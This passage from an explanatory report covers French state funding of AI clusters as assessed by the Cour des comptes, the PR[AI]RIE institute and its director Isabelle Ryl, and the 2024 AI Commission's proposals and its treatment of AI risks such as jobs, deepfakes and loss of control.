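The auditors liked that all nine new clusters have the same status, that teaching is now part of their job, and that company pledges were mostly well above the required minimum of 20%. Together, the clusters are supposed to train 101,600 people in 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in one international AI ranking between September 2024 and September 2025, but it is too early to credit the clusters with much. By 30 June 2025, the state had paid out only €61 million of their €360 million.

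The most serious objection is that the grants mainly pay for temporary contracts. The Cour argues that a university needs permanent teachers to build lasting degree programmes. PR[AI]RIE had given a similar warning about its own teaching project, so this general finding very probably applies to Paris. The state planned a €40 million scheme to fund chairs on condition that universities created permanent posts, but it had committed none of the money by mid-2025 and moved the scheme to the next phase of the strategy.

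The Cour proposes that the state stop funding AI research through a succession of competitive calls. Instead, the state would write AI research and teaching into its multi-year contracts with universities, review their performance regularly, and set targets for permanent staff. This would suit the Paris institute, which has already had to win its funding twice. The Cour also wants public laboratories to favour French companies in their joint research, though it admits that this is difficult to reconcile with scientific excellence. That could be awkward for PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, because both of the co-funders the Cour names for it belong to American groups.

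It is also unclear who will evaluate the clusters. ANR manages the grants, but Inria steers the programme, and the Cour considers Inria's role in monitoring and evaluation unsettled. Inria is a partner in PR[AI]RIE-PSAI and several other clusters, so if it took a larger role, it would be assessing projects in which it has a stake.

The Cour considers four of the seven recommendations from 2023 implemented and two partly implemented. The state has not acted on the remaining one, which was to work out how many teachers and researchers with AI training it will need. The Cour counts the recommendation on the centres' missions and funding as implemented because the clusters have a common label and five-year grants, although it also criticises the state for shortening those grants from seven years.

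In July 2026 Antoine Valentin submitted a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, asking for an account of the first two phases of the national AI strategy, objective by objective. The National Assembly's page for the question shows no reply.

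## What Ryl says the institute is for and what she says about AI

Ryl has described PR[AI]RIE as a way to advance knowledge of AI and have a real effect on society. Since the institute's renewal in 2024, she has also argued for bringing more academic disciplines into the field. She usually speaks briefly, as head of the institute or on behalf of PSL, so her goals for AI research are easier to find than her views on AI itself. She also contributed to a 2021 article about the institute and a 2024 government report. Both discuss reliability, jobs and other risks in more detail, but she shares responsibility for each with several other people.

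### The aims she set out in 2019

The institute held a series of talks on AI in society on 2 October 2019, the day of its official inauguration. The subjects included recruitment, privacy, the environment, health and transport. The programme lists a joint twenty-minute presentation of the institute by Ponce and Ryl near the start (PRAIRIE, 2019).

In a statement published by Université de Paris (2019), Ryl said the project united very different partners around a single aim, advancing knowledge of AI "with a real impact on society". She said the institute would naturally work with the other 3IAs and with institutes in the Paris region such as DATAIA and SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. In her view, the mix of scientists present that day showed how open the institute wanted to be.

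Ryl did not say what kind of impact she meant or how to recognise it, but she put knowledge first. The partners who shared this aim presumably included the sixteen companies. This fits the gamble she and Ponce later described, of getting companies to fund fundamental research together.

Her promise to cooperate was more specific. She offered to work with DATAIA and SCAI, which did not have the 3IA label and so were outside the state's chosen network. There is some evidence that she kept her word. The institute organised a French-German workshop with the Technical University of Munich, planned for May 2021, which was to include researchers from all four 3IAs, SCAI and Hi! PARIS. Her work coordinating the Paris region's AI research programme is also consistent with the promise. But in 2023 the Cour des comptes still wanted France's AI centres to work together more closely.

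### What "impact" meant by 2021

In July 2021 Ryl, Ponce, the three deputy scientific directors and the project manager presented the institute in *Bulletin No 113* of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence (AfIA). They wrote that PR[AI]RIE wanted to become a world leader in AI research and higher education, with a real impact on the economy and society.

Most of the article is about health and transport, and its examples suggest that the authors saw impact mainly as useful tools and new companies. Stanley Durrleman's team, for instance, built models of how Alzheimer's and Parkinson's progress, using data from patients whom doctors had observed only a few times. It is hard to separate changes caused by the disease from differences between patients. According to the article, the models could predict the course of the disease in new patients several years ahead. The authors expected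 this to help researchers choose the best time to test a drug.

Sonio, the prenatal ultrasound company, was working on a tool that suggests during a scan which anomalies the doctor should look for next. It had to handle about 2,000 anomalies and signs and about 300 diseases. Jean-Baptiste Masson's laboratory had written software for viewing medical images in virtual reality, and the start-up Avatar Medical was developing it further for planning surgery.

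The authors counted three start-ups created within the institute since 2019: Avatar Medical, Sonio and Pluton. The Cour des comptes later counted the same number for all four 3IAs combined. The authors chose these examples to present their own institute, so the examples are a good guide to what they valued but not to how typical the results were.

The article also comes closer than Ryl's shorter statements to discussing what can go wrong with AI. In medical imaging, the authors wanted doctors to be able to interpret a model so they could judge and validate its method. For cars, they used the American Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which runs from simple assistance at level 1 to a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals at level 5. Expensive private cars had reached level 2, which includes keeping the car in the centre of its lane. French manufacturers were aiming for "2+", where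 the driver can hand over both speed and steering in certain conditions but must be able to take back control at any moment.

The authors thought that cars at level 3 and above would need major scientific progress before they could drive safely in large cities without extra infrastructure. Engineers would have to make the systems more reliable and find ways to certify them. The authors thought safe self-driving might come sooner in simpler settings, such as a shuttle on a fixed route or a delivery robot in a small area. They also wanted systems that could learn from far fewer labelled examples and adapt to changing conditions.

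This is a practical idea of safety, concerned with whether a doctor or a driver can depend on a particular system. Ryl and her co-authors treated it as a research problem that the institute's chair holders could work on. Ponce and his deputies probably contributed more of the scientific detail than Ryl, whose career has been mostly in management.

### The case for more disciplines

Université PSL's press review lists Ryl's interview with POC Media on 2 October 2024 under the headline "Widen the range of disciplines to support the spread of AI". The new state grant had begun the day before, and Ryl was explaining a policy PSL had already adopted in its plans for the money, though she may well have helped shape it.

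At the inauguration in 2019, the founders had already called ethics and the social sciences very important to the institute, and wanted to teach AI to students who would specialise in other subjects. But the 2021 article had only one sentence on ethics and the social sciences, and its scientific sections were about health and transport. It will therefore be a real change if the institute now spends a substantial part of its grant on the humanities.

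A good argument for the change is that some of the lawyers, historians and teachers who will use AI need to understand it well enough to notice when it is wrong, and computer scientists alone cannot teach them how it affects their own subjects. However, the grant is fixed, so a chair for a philosopher leaves less money for machine learning. The new chairs could make up for that if they also help the AI specialists with their research.

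### Science at the Paris summit

France hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Ryl assessed it on the television channel BFM TV on 13 February, and News Tank published an interview with her on 18 February under the headline "For once, science was not put to one side".

With the words "for once", she seems to be complaining that scientists had played too small a part in earlier events. She was also speaking for a university with an interest in the subject, since the same headline announces new courses at PSL. Her remark is about the attention that science received and does not show whether she thought the governments had reached good decisions.

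Université PSL's press review covers all of the university's experts, so opinions quoted in it may not be Ryl's. On 22 February 2025, for example, BFM TV ran a piece on gender equality in AI whose headline quoted an unnamed speaker about men reproducing their biases. That headline is not evidence of Ryl's views on gender.

In October 2025, Ryl joined the scientist Eric Vanden-Eijnden and the film director Michel Hazanavicius on a Radio France programme about AI as a technological and social revolution, according to Ground News' *Ia, Science and Society* (2025). Christophe Galfard presented it from a history festival in Blois.

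### Her seat on the AI Commission

Ryl was one of the 15 experts on the government's AI Commission, which the Prime Minister set up in September 2023. Its task was to adapt the 2018 national strategy to the rapid growth of generative AI, which produces text and images. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, led the commission. They presented the results to members of parliament on 26 March 2024, about two weeks after giving their report to President Macron. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) records the hearing.

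The commission interviewed more than 600 people, consulted about 7,000 members of the public through an app, and met every Friday at the Collège de France. Bouverot described the report as collective work. The co-chairs did not tell parliament which members had argued for which proposals, so the report shows what Ryl was willing to be associated with rather than what she would have written alone.

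Its main message was that France should spend much more. Aghion said the state had committed about €3 billion over eight years, and the commission wanted €5 billion a year for five years. That would raise annual spending about thirteenfold, although he said the new total would be only 0.3% of all public expenditure. The 25 recommendations included a €10 billion investment fund, with €3 billion from the state and the rest from private sources.

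Several of the proposals concerned the kind of work that Ryl manages:

- **Research:** The commission wanted an experiment in improving working conditions for public researchers, because American companies offered pay and conditions that French laboratories could not match.
- **Teaching:** It wanted universities to combine AI with major subjects such as law, history and finance. Ryl made a similar case for more disciplines that October.
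- **Health data:** Researchers currently need permission before they can use certain medical data. The commission proposed to drop this requirement and check afterwards whether they had followed the rules.

The first of these suggests that the 3IA chairs had not solved the recruitment problem that Pailhès described in 2019.

Ryl had a professional interest in more money for AI research, as any head of a laboratory would. The state was also assessing the Paris cluster bid while she worked on the commission. But a separate committee of experts judged the bids, and there is no sign that her work there affected the outcome.

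The commission wanted to limit the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which had backed PR[AI]RIE when it opened. Aghion said that the three companies dominated cloud computing, and he wanted European competition rules to cover every stage of AI production. Ryl was a member of the commission, but her own opinion on this point is unknown.

### What the commission said about risk

Bouverot told parliament that AI carried risks, especially for society and the environment, and that people should deal with them early. She said people had noticed some of the dangers of social networks too late. She called the commission's general attitude "reasoned optimism".

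The co-chairs spent more time on jobs than on any other danger. The commission had studied a large sample of French companies over three or four years and found that those adopting AI created more jobs than they cut. But employment appeared to fall in administration and marketing where companies used AI for those tasks. Based on this, the co-chairs expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic rise in economic growth.

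This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Companies that adopt AI may already be growing faster than others, and they may take customers from competitors that then cut jobs. A study with three or four years of follow-up, finished by early 2024, must also have dealt mostly with AI adopted before ChatGPT appeared, so it provides little evidence about how more capable systems will affect employment.

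Bouverot suggested countering deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) by marking AI-generated videos, punishing fraudulent and anti-democratic uses, and teaching people about the problem from nursery school on. She also regretted that the commission had been unable to deal better with AI's environmental impact, on which there was little data.

Bouverot also argued for public research on grounds other than economic growth. The European Union had just adopted the AI Act, its main law on AI, and she said regulators would need good, independent public research to help them apply it. She wanted places to study the risks of AI and inform public debate, and gave the example of a new institute for AI and society, which the École normale supérieure and Paris Dauphine had founded in complete independence from the large technology companies.

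Both founders of that institute and the leaders of PR[AI]RIE-PSAI belong to PSL. The university therefore has one institute that takes money from large technology companies and another that stays independent of them. There is a case for having both, because research with companies gives scientists access to real problems and data, while people studying the harm those companies might do need to be free to criticise them.

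After the hearing, critics published a counter-report calling the commission's work a missed opportunity to examine the risks of AI. The hearing partly supports this criticism, since neither co-chair discussed the possibility that people might lose control of very capable AI systems, and none of the members of parliament asked about it. The commission took several other risks seriously, but it presented the failure to invest as the greatest danger to France.

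Searches under Ryl's name turn up no statement by her on catastrophic risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. She may have discussed either in a broadcast or a longer interview, since such searches could easily miss a passing remark. She also takes no position on regulation or technological sovereignty in the statements quoted here. The commission's members produced its report together, so her membership does not show what she herself thinks about these subjects.
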